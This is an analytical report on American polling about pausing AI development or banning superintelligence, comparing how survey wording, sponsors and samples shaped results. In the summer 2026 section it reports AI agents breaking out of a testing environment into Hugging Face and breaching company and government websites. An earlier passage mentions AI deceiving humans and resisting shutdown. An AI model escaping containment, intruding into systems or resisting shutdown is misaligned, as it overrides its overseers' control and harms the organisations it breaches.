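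The 73% is nevertheless believable. It is close to YouGov's 72% from a year earlier, and in April 2025 Quinnipiac University found that 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

### How definitions and sponsorship affected the answers

The survey described expert-level AI as autonomous systems that perform "as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", and superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The same people answered questions about both, so the differences in their answers show how much the definition matters. The share who said the AI should not be developed until proven safe, or should never be developed, was 57% for expert-level AI and 64% for superhuman AI. The share who said "never" rose more, from 17% to 30%.

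The descriptions differed in other ways too, so the threshold may not explain the whole change. Respondents read that, according to critics, expert-level AI carried "significant" risks and superhuman AI carried "extreme" ones. The promised benefits also went from "many" to "enormous". The description of superhuman AI included a warning that expert-level AI might lead to it within months or even weeks.

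Bryson Gillette's survey treated the case for superhuman AI fairly, asking respondents to rate six possible benefits and six risks. 67% considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build it, and 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to. But if the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, respondents had just thought about extinction and loss of control when they gave their overall position. The 64% would then reflect the views of people who had spent several minutes considering superintelligence, unlike most voters.

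The survey does not settle whether learning about AI would increase support for a ban. Among people who scored highly on a test of what AI can already do, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. Bryson Gillette infers that knowing more makes people more cautious. But the test counted deceiving humans and acting to prevent its own shutdown as things AI can already do, and people who already feared AI were more likely to get these items right. The pattern reversed when respondents rated their own knowledge, though self-ratings are unreliable too. Of those not bought in, 55% said they had only basic knowledge or none, while 36% of those bought in claimed advanced or expert knowledge.

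The stated margin of error, ±2.2 points, assumes a simple random sample of 2,000 and makes no allowance for weighting. The report describes all respondents as "randomly selected" without explaining how many came from the panel or how the panel recruited them. The true uncertainty is therefore larger. It is unlikely to be large enough to cast doubt on the 64% majority, but it makes it hard to tell whether "never" or "not until safe" was the more popular answer.

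The clearest risk from sponsorship is in the choice of question. Almost a year later, Politico asked people to choose between a pause on more advanced models and continued development. According to Common Dreams, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose continuing. Support for the pause was 16 points lower than the institute had found for an immediate pause, even though alarm about AI had grown since then. The institute's question asked about the pause on its own and included a reassuring condition, "until safety is proven", both of which probably raised support. An independent pollster using the same format might have found a similar majority.

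### From a statement to a movement

Few Americans worry much about superintelligence. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A coalition that wanted mass support therefore had reason to raise other concerns about AI as well.

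On 4 March 2026 the institute and its allies published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They had drafted it in workshops and approved it at a meeting in New Orleans. The institute counts 33 principles in it, while Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34. The principles cover protections for children, labels on AI-generated content, legal liability for developers, and limits on corporate monopolies. One repeats the demand of the October statement almost word for word, with the same two conditions. Another would forbid AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist being shut down, however intelligent it is.

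This broader programme brought in organisations that had little history with AI safety. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies all endorsed it. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes a statement in which Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant people and families. The preamble's warning that companies want to replace workers in most jobs also gives unions a reason to join.

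An endorsement of 33 principles is weak evidence of commitment to any one of them. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a Future of Life Institute draft for the New Orleans meeting, required signatories only to "agree with the spirit" of the list. The Project Liberty Institute signed the final version but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. A teachers' union that signed because of chatbots in children's bedrooms may not use its political influence on superintelligence. The full list of organisations also includes the San Joaquin River Club and many small businesses, so its length means little.

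The institute's polling suggests that the superintelligence principle had wide support but was not the most popular. In results published with the declaration, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. In a March survey of 1,004 likely voters from web panels, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The rise from 64% in October isn't evidence of growing support, because the October survey covered all adults and asked a different question. In February the institute had also launched an advertising campaign to influence public opinion, costing up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which had Senate races in 2026.

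### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the institute hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom. Nearly 300 people attended, including clergy and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Bannon spoke directly after Sanders. Months earlier the institute's head of communications, Ben Cumming, had told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing".

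Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, reports that both men consider unchecked AI dangerous, think Washington is too slow to control it, and distrust the companies. Sanders accused technology leaders of putting profit first and challenged them to stop funding super PACs that oppose candidates who favour strict rules (super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

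Sanders and Bannon differ over what makes AI dangerous. Sanders talked about machines that surpass human intelligence and escape control, and about the loss of tens of millions of jobs. Bannon said "We're not doomers" and talked about a contest over national power and the arrogance of AI's makers.

Sanders and Bannon disagree most over China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home. He would cut off chips and technology and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

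In principle the two plans could be combined. If export controls slowed Chinese developers, the United States would risk less by stopping first, and an offer to relax the controls might give China a reason to sign a treaty. But Bannon was not proposing to trade the controls for a treaty. China would have little reason to accept limits and inspections from a country intent on cutting it off permanently, and without its agreement an American ban would not stop Chinese companies. Putting the quarantine first could also delay domestic restrictions for years.

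The two men also disagree on who should act. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law. Bannon thought that would take too long and called for executive action, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). A president can issue an order far more quickly than Congress can pass a statute, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly, which is a serious weakness for a restriction that may have to last decades.

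Sanders's bill also goes further than the coalition's text because its ban is permanent. Bengio, who endorsed both the statement and the declaration, hopes to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he could support Sanders's ban at first and still want it lifted later.

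## Early 2026: support for a ban when regulation is also offered

In March 2026, 55% of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many of the new pessimists had probably been undecided, because the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4 points, to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Unfamiliarity does not obviously explain the change, since the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people by dialling random phone numbers rather than using an opt-in panel.

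The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found similar results in February and March, when 42% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one. Most people in both polls thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (74% in Quinnipiac's and 65% in Annenberg's), but they could want anything from labels on AI-generated pictures to a ban on superintelligence.

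The AI Policy Institute's survey of 10–11 June 2026 is more informative because it offered the same respondents a ban, mandatory standards and no regulation, two at a time. The respondents were 1,007 likely voters recruited from opt-in panels.

### The wording of the questions

The AI Policy Institute published the full description of each policy with its results. Under "No regulation", AI systems "would not be subject to regulatory requirements" and "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models". Companies that produce the models would face no additional regulation.

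The "Ban" option would make "building AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" illegal "for the time being". Companies could build them only "after more research has been conducted to prove that these systems would be safe".

Mandatory standards appeared in the questionnaire as "Regulatory guardrails". Under this option, companies developing advanced AI "would be mandated to implement safety measures and security standards" for their most advanced models. Those models would need protections against extreme risks, such as people using AI to make bioweapons and AI "evading human control".

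Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, with 19% unsure. They preferred standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, with 13% unsure. They also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%.

Earlier in the questionnaire, 82% of voters agreed that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" that "they can control them", while 8% disagreed and 10% were unsure.

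The AI Policy Institute got almost the same results in January, when it put the forced choices to 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 62% to 20%, but preferred standards to the ban by 64% to 22% (*Generic Toplines*, 2026). The agreement makes it unlikely that the June result was due to sampling error. It does less to rule out an effect of the wording, which was nearly identical both times, or any bias shared by the web panels.

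### How the same voters gave all three answers

The two seemingly contradictory results for the ban are what one would expect if most voters regard standards as a sensible middle position between no regulation and a ban. When standards were the alternative, 8% of voters chose no regulation and 21% chose the ban. The remaining 71% preferred standards or were unsure.

When standards were not an option, support for the ban rose 42 points, from 21% to 63%, while support for no regulation rose 9 points, from 8% to 17%. The rest were unsure. If everyone who chose the ban or no regulation in the three-way question made the same choice again, those who had preferred standards chose the ban over no regulation by more than four to one. This is an inference, because the published figures do not track individuals between questions. But at least 29% of voters must have chosen the ban in one question and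 standards in the other, because the 63% who chose the ban and the 66% who chose standards add up to 129%.

The 82% is compatible with either policy. A voter who wants companies to demonstrate control before they build smarter-than-human AI could see either a ban or mandatory standards as the way to make them do it. The statement also doesn't mention a law, so even some opponents of regulation could agree with it as a description of how responsible companies should behave.

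Few voters are likely to have compared these policies before the survey. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended a week earlier, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People who give an issue so little attention probably judged each pair of options when they saw it, so their answers would depend heavily on how the options were described.

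### How the descriptions affected the result

The survey's "ban" was a pause on all AI more powerful than today's, so someone who wants to forbid only superintelligence could reasonably choose standards instead. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how many voters would prefer a ban on superintelligence to mandatory standards, and it is probably too low. In Bryson Gillette's October 2025 survey, more people wanted to permanently rule out superhuman AI than expert-level AI, which suggests that a narrower ban would have more support.

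The ban's wording may instead have increased support, because people who would oppose a permanent ban could accept one that lasted only "for the time being".

The description of standards did not suggest that the guardrails might fail. A voter who took it at face value would have expected standards to provide both stronger AI and safety, while the ban offered safety only after a delay. But in its report on the survey, the AI Policy Institute notes that researchers have long considered reliable shutdown an open problem. Voters who knew this might have had less confidence in the standards.

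The "no regulation" option was unusually easy to reject because it not only meant no new rules but also put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. In the January poll, voters favoured holding AI companies legally responsible when people use their models to cause serious harm, by 68% to 15%. Some of the 63% who chose the ban in June may therefore have been objecting to freeing companies from responsibility. An option that left existing law in place would have been a fairer comparison.

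The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of these three choices contains no counterargument. None of them mentions slower innovation, lost economic benefits or competition with China. Other questions in the survey did include counterarguments. When the institute asked about a bill requiring safety tests before release, and included the objection that it would slow innovation and give government too much control, voters still supported the bill by 71% to 13%. This is good evidence that voters can still support mandatory standards after hearing an opposing argument.

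There is no equivalent evidence for the ban, because the institute asked about it only without stating any drawbacks. The closest evidence comes from a question on working with other countries towards shared safety standards. That question gave an opposing case that included China continuing to develop AI "without restrictions", and people supported the standards by 55% to 26% overall and 49% to 33% among Republicans. That objection is stronger against a ban on stronger AI than against shared standards, so support for the ban would probably fall below 63% if the question mentioned China.

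The order of the options may have affected the results slightly. The published questionnaire lists the winning option second in all three pairs. If every respondent saw that order, a habit of choosing the last option could have added a few points, but it could hardly explain leads of 45 points or more.

### The same test with data centres

The institute also asked about a local ban on new data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Under the ban, "new data centers would not be allowed to be built in your community". When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow the data centres. When the alternative included guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow data centres.

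The guardrails "could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules", protections against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. None of these would directly lower an electricity bill or save water. But among the 65% of adults who opposed a local AI data centre in the Quinnipiac University poll, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, so it is a little surprising that support for the ban fell by a third when rules for AI systems were also offered.

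Some of those supporters may have been worried about AI itself or about jobs, which Quinnipiac did not list as reasons. Others may have chosen the regulated option because it sounded like a reasonable compromise, whatever the rules contained. If so, the same preference for compromise would have increased support for standards in the main questions, but the survey cannot show by how much.

Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell by two-thirds, from 63% to 21%, when the alternative was standards rather than no regulation, while support for a ban on data centres fell by one-third. This is probably because the AI standards dealt with the same danger as the AI ban, whereas most of a neighbour's objections to a data centre would remain after Congress had regulated the models inside it.

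The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims "majority support" for a data centre with guardrails. A majority preferred it only when the alternative was an unregulated data centre, by 73% to 6%. When the alternative was a ban, the regulated data centre led with 47%, short of a majority. Democrats were evenly split, at 44% each, while Republicans preferred the regulated data centre to a ban by 54% to 29%.

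### Differences by party, age and education

The table gives the share of each group that chose the ban over no regulation, the share that chose it over standards, and the share that agreed companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI. The figures come from the full results and group breakdowns that the AI Policy Institute (2026) published.

| Group | Ban over no regulation | Ban over standards | Wait until controllable |
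|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 21% | 82% |
| Democrats | 73% | 26% | 84% |
| Republicans | 56% | 18% | 83% |
| Independents | 60% | 19% | 79% |
| Aged 18–34 | 64% | 24% | 76% |
| Aged 35–49 | 53% | 20% | 75% |
| Aged 50–64 | 61% | 19% | 83% |
| Aged 65 and over | 74% | 21% | 91% |
| Men | 58% | 21% | 83% |
| Women | 68% | 21% | 82% |
| College graduates | 63% | 13% | 85% |
| Non-graduates | 63% | 25% | 81% |

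Margins of error for the age groups are as wide as 9 points, so small differences between them mean little. The parties differed most when the choice was between the ban and no regulation, with Republicans less willing than Democrats to choose the ban, though a majority still did. When the choice was between the ban and standards, the parties differed by 8 points, which could be chance in a survey this size. The gap is probably real, because January's larger poll had a similar one, with 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans choosing the ban. It matters little, since both parties chose standards by more than two to one.

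Among voters aged 65 and over, 73% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The older voters were also much more likely to agree that companies should wait, but no more likely to prefer the ban to standards (21% against 24%). Similarly, women were more concerned than men and more willing to choose the ban over no regulation, but no more willing to choose it over standards. Greater worry about AI seems to make people reject having no rules, but doesn't seem to make them want a ban when rules are available.

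Respondents' choices between the ban and standards differed most by education. Non-graduates were almost twice as likely as graduates to choose the ban, although the two groups were equally likely to prefer it to no regulation. Graduates may have more faith that regulators can make standards work. More graduates (73%) than non-graduates (58%) also supported giving the federal government's AI testing office a permanent basis in law, which is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

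### Do voters want a ban or just some rules?

The AI Policy Institute interprets support for the ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The fall in support from 63% to 21% is strong evidence for this, as is the finding that the most worried groups did not favour the ban over standards.

The AI Policy Institute has an interest in the result. Its press release, *New Polling* (2026), describes the institute's purpose as educating policymakers and the public about the need for public oversight of AI to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and mentions a sister organisation that advocates legislation. The release covers the January poll and another in eight states. It highlights 81% support for standards and omits the questions about a ban. However, the institute published the ban results in full, and an organisation worried about superintelligence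 has no obvious reason to make a ban look unpopular.

A campaigner for a ban could read the same survey differently. Most voters want companies to demonstrate control before building smarter-than-human AI, and many chose standards because the description included keeping AI under human control. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a law that required control would forbid building one. On this view, many voters who chose standards want a conditional ban on superintelligence and rejected only the much broader ban in the question. That would be consistent with the Future of Life Institute's own poll earlier in 2026, in which 69% of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

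This argument is a good reason not to treat the 66% as opposition to banning superintelligence. But it assumes voters would insist on the control requirement once it blocked development. A regulator might accept a company's safety tests as sufficient, and some voters might be happy with that. The survey also doesn't specify whether a company would have to prove anything before building one of the "most advanced models" its standards would cover. If regulators checked models only before release, a company could build a superintelligence before any check took place.

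The institute's interpretation is more convincing for the ban it tested. Most voters do not want to halt all stronger AI if they can have binding safety rules instead. We don't know whether they would also choose rules over a ban on superintelligence, because the survey did not include that choice.

A pollster could settle much of the disagreement by asking voters what the law should do when safety standards can't achieve their purpose. The question would describe a situation in which no company can yet show that it could control an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Voters would then choose between forbidding companies to build such an AI until they can show this and letting them build one as long as they follow federal safety standards. The question would need to make clear that less powerful AI could continue to improve under either policy, state the main drawback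 of each, and randomize the order of the answers. If most voters chose the standards, the institute's reading would hold for superintelligence too. If most chose to forbid it, the campaigner would be right that the June survey missed majority support for a conditional ban.

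## Polls after the AI incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reports followed of agents breaching the websites of companies, research institutions and government agencies (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026). In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that many colleagues privately feared superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at the company, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, though he called the risk from present models low, Common Dreams reported. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development,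 and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

### What pollsters asked that September

About a week after the Sanders–Casar proposal was announced, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% would support the proposal and 25% would oppose it. The results came out the day after Coxon resigned, so most respondents had probably answered before they could read his warning, though they had already had weeks to hear about the Hugging Face incident.

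Politico and Public First, a London research firm, instead asked people to choose between pausing and continuing AI development. According to Politico's summary, quoted by Common Dreams, 48% favoured "pausing development of more advanced AI models" and 31% favoured continued development. The question was not about superintelligence. The interviews began the day after Amodei published his essay.

Two other pollsters gave people the option of slowing AI development. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans wanted to slow it, but very few wanted to stop it completely. When Quinnipiac University offered four options for what AI companies in the United States should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". Quinnipiac probably found more support for stopping than CBS did because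 its option allowed development to resume.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of AI development in their joint poll, but not about what anyone should do. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pointer treats the answers as a policy preference, writing that 70% of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", but people can find a change too fast without wanting the government to restrain it. Some people who are comfortable with the current speed may also choose a slower one when a pollster offers it. In the same week, 77% chose one of Quinnipiac's two most restrictive options, 13 points more than said "too fast" in the AP-NORC poll.

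Bryson Gillette, which had surveyed the public for the Future of Life Institute a year earlier, asked registered voters about superintelligence, defined as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

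Some of the 58% may have objected only to companies building superintelligence. When the firm asked adults in 2025 who should determine how superhuman AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A voter who would trust an international laboratory with superintelligence could oppose OpenAI building it and still reject a ban.

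The table lists the six polls. Quinnipiac's dates and sample size come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

| Pollster | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Early September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
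| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Pausing more advanced models or continuing development | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Most would slow it, very few would stop it completely |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Four options for AI companies | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
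| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Bryson Gillette | End of September | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligence | 58% oppose |

Four of the six polls came from news organisations and universities, so there is less reason to suspect a sponsor's influence than with much of the earlier polling. The main exception is the Data for Progress poll. Common Dreams paraphrases the poll's question, and small choices in how the firm described the bill could have changed the result by several points. All six polls predate the November 2026 midterm elections.

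### Why support was 68% in one poll and 48% in another

Chance explains little of the 20-point gap between Data for Progress and Politico. Two simple random samples of these sizes would rarely differ by more than about 3.3 points. If weighting reduced both polls' precision as much as it seems to have reduced that of the AI Policy Institute's June survey, that figure would rise to only about 4.5 points.

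People without an opinion account for much more of the difference between the two polls. Only 7% of Data for Progress's respondents neither supported nor opposed the proposal, whereas 22% of Politico's said they didn't know. Opposition differed by just 6 points, at 25% and 31%. Among people who took a side, support was 73% in the Data for Progress poll and 61% in Politico's, so a 12-point gap remains.

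Some of the extra uncertainty came from the sample. Politico surveyed all adults, including many who do not vote. The Blaze reports that only 16% of Trump's 2024 voters and 13% of those on the left didn't know, so the remaining respondents must have been much less sure. If they made up a third of the sample, about 37% of them had no answer. Data for Progress interviewed likely voters, which excluded most of these people. But the difference in samples cannot be the main reason for the gap between the two polls, because a simple average of Politico's two groups of voters still gives only 51% for a pause.

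How a pollster handles "not sure" can have a larger effect. In a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, 52% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 19% approved and 29% were not sure (*Trump and AI*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, AP-NORC put disapproval at 67%, according to the Los Angeles Times. Opinion of Trump may have worsened a little in between, and AP-NORC polled all adults rather than likely voters. But it seems more likely that many of the unsure voters leaned against him and would have said so if the format had encouraged them to choose. Some of Politico's 22% may also have leaned towards a pause.

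Data for Progress also asked about the bill's ban and its pause together, though people can judge them differently. Combining them could have raised or lowered support. If respondents had supported the package only when they liked both parts, it could not have been more popular than the less popular part. But people probably judge a package by the part that strikes them most. Someone frightened by the idea of superintelligence might accept a pause to get the ban, and someone who wants a pause might overlook the word "permanently". The 68% therefore doesn't measure support for the permanent ban alone.

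The promise of safety rules is a more convincing reason for the higher figure. Sanders and Casar would end the pause once a new regulator had its rules in place, and most Americans want regulation. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Many of these people would presumably accept a pause if it led to the standards. Neither option in Politico's summary included such a promise, so people who wanted rules had to guess whether a pause or continued development was more likely to produce them.

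The remaining difference is in the alternatives the polls offered. Voters who opposed the bill in the Data for Progress poll were rejecting restrictions without endorsing anything in particular. Politico's respondents could choose "continued development", which sounds more attractive than a simple no and is compatible with regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's June results, 63% supported a halt when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% did when it was mandatory standards. Politico's 48% falls between the two, as one might expect, because continued development is more attractive than no regulation but less reassuring than mandatory standards.

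Quinnipiac's four options help show who was behind Politico's 48%. If everyone who wanted to stop development until its safety could be evaluated would also have chosen Politico's pause, they account for 30 of the 48 points. The other 18 would have come mostly from the 47% who wanted to slow down, so fewer than four in ten of that group preferred a pause to continuing. This calculation is rough because it combines two samples, but it suggests that a choice between pausing and continuing splits a large group who want neither.

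Sanders and Casar can fairly cite the 68%, because a support-or-oppose question resembles a yes-or-no vote in Congress. But members of Congress can also propose alternatives. If a rival bill set safety standards without a halt, voters would face a choice like the one in the Quinnipiac poll, where 30% wanted to stop, or the AI Policy Institute poll, where 21% did. Support for the Sanders–Casar bill would probably fall substantially if there were a credible milder bill.

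### Differences by party and age

Among Republicans, 63% supported the bill, as did 72% of Democrats and 70% of independents and third-party voters. The parties were further apart in the later polls. Politico found that Trump's voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, while people on the left favoured one by 58% to 28%. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Pointer.

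The party gap was 9 points in the first poll, 14 in the second and 22 in the third, but the three pollsters asked different questions, which is enough to explain the increase. In June, the AI Policy Institute had already found a 17-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who chose a ban over no regulation. The increase is therefore not clear evidence that a partisan split began in September, when Trump publicly dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax".

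Common Dreams does not report whether Data for Progress told respondents that Sanders, a prominent figure on the left, had proposed the bill. If the pollster did, the 63% support among Republicans is remarkable, because they were backing a political opponent's idea. If it didn't, some of that support would probably disappear once Republicans learned that Sanders had proposed the bill and that their own president opposed it.

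Neither party was widely trusted on AI. Pointer reports that 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. In AP-NORC results reported by the Los Angeles Times, about three in ten of each party's supporters said neither party was better equipped to handle AI. A party that adopted a popular position on AI might therefore gain support.

Young adults were the most negative about AI in two of the autumn polls. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. In an October survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, 65% of people under 30 and 53% of those aged 40 and over called AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In June, by contrast, the AI Policy Institute had found that older people were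 far more likely than younger people to be more concerned than excited about AI.

The generations probably did not swap views over the summer. The institute surveyed only likely voters, using opt-in panels, and young people who vote regularly may be more optimistic than those who don't. ABC's pollster, Ipsos, surveyed the whole adult population, using a panel it recruits by random sampling. The questions also measured different things, since a young person could be excited by AI and still think it bad for society.

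### Did the incidents change opinion?

The September polls gave no pre-July results for identically worded questions about a ban or a pause, so they cannot show directly whether support grew. Data for Progress could not have asked its question earlier, because Sanders and Casar had only just announced the bill. Pew last asked its long-running question about whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in June, a month too early to measure any effect of the incidents.

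The best available comparison is Quinnipiac University's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, while the share expecting more good stayed at 34%.

A 2-point fall in pessimism could easily be due to chance. Quinnipiac's September poll had a margin of error of ±3.5 points. If weighting reduced precision by the same proportion in March, the margin of error on the change between the two polls is about 4.8 points. The true change could then be between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. That range excludes anything close to the 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026, which was the largest known rise on this question and came before the incidents.

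This is good evidence that people's expectations for their own lives did not worsen much over the summer, but weaker evidence about their fear of superintelligence. A person might be happy using a chatbot at work and still worry about what companies will build next. The ABC News survey found a similar gap: 57% called AI bad for society, and 49% called it bad for them personally. News about agents breaking into companies' systems seems more likely to affect people's views of what AI does to society than of what it does to them, and no pollster has published results from before July for an identically worded question about society.

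Two other repeated questions do show a change, but over a longer period. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. The summer may have contributed, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the preceding year and a half, during which Quinnipiac's measure also worsened sharply. An AP poll published in mid-September found about two-thirds of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, Common Dreams reports. Agents escaping their tests have no obvious connection with water or electricity use, so the rise suggests that many people were becoming more negative about AI in general, whatever they had heard about Hugging Face.

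It is easy to find a false trend in polls on the speed of AI development. In February, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In May, the figure was 71% in YouGov's poll for The Economist, according to TechRadar. AP-NORC's 64% in September could be read as a small rise from February or a sizeable fall from May.

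The similar Pew and AP-NORC results are misleading because far more people took no position in Pew's poll. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Excluding Pew's unsure respondents raises its February share saying "too fast" to 75%. On that basis, the share fell by 11 points during months of alarming AI incidents, which is hard to believe. More likely, unsure people tend to choose "about right" when they have to answer. In AP-NORC's poll, 27% chose "about right", compared with 19% in Pew's.

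Questions about human extinction produced an even wider range of results:

- Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
- Politico found 63% who thought there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That includes 20% who called the risk significant and 17% who thought it almost certain to happen.
- ABC News found 33% who saw a high risk of extinction.

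The last figure, or the 37% in Politico's top two categories, is higher than the 27% of registered voters who considered extinction likely in a poll from around the beginning of June, but this may not mean that concern increased. "Likely" is a stricter standard than "high risk", since many people would call a one-in-five chance of extinction a high risk without thinking it likely.

The polls on superintelligence itself are also hard to compare. Bryson Gillette's result was 64% in October 2025 and 58% a year later, but the 2025 total included adults who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe. The 2026 question asked registered voters about companies building it, and those who would accept it once proven safe may have been unsure how to answer.

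Two polls of likely voters are more closely matched. In March, 69% in a Future of Life Institute poll wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, and in September 68% supported the Sanders–Casar proposal. Opinion may still have changed modestly, since the wording differed and both organisations may have preferred a particular result. But the public probably did not go from divided to supportive over the summer, because large majorities were already in favour in the spring when asked a support-or-oppose question.

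*Trump and AI*, a poll from mid-September, used a sample very similar to that of the AI Policy Institute's June survey, with the same number of likely voters from web panels and weighting by the same characteristics. Its four published questions were about Trump's performance and about priorities. In the poll, 76% of respondents, and 73% of Republicans, put safety first in AI, while 12% of respondents put innovation first. The published questions did not repeat the June survey's choice between a ban and mandatory standards, so they don't show whether support for the ban had grown from 21%.

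There are some signs that the incidents affected what people feared, if not how much. In the ABC News survey, 73% of people rated AI hacking secure computer systems as a high risk, including majorities in every party and age group. That was the largest share for any risk whose results The Pulse of NH reports, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs. This would make sense after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into companies, but without an earlier poll to compare it with, the result could equally reflect years of ordinary data breaches.

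Even after months of reports about AI agents escaping human control, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and only 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so concern about autonomous AI extends beyond that 33%. The case for banning superintelligence rests largely on the risk of losing control of AI, so people who mainly fear criminals and hostile governments may be satisfied instead with rules on who can use AI and for what.

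## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the response in Congress

The proposal that Data for Progress tested in early September 2026 became a formal bill within weeks. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Axios had called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. In March he had tried to slow the industry less directly by introducing S. 4214, a bill to halt construction of data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. He had no cosponsors at the time, according to the text published by the U.S. Senate (2026).

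### A narrower definition of superintelligence

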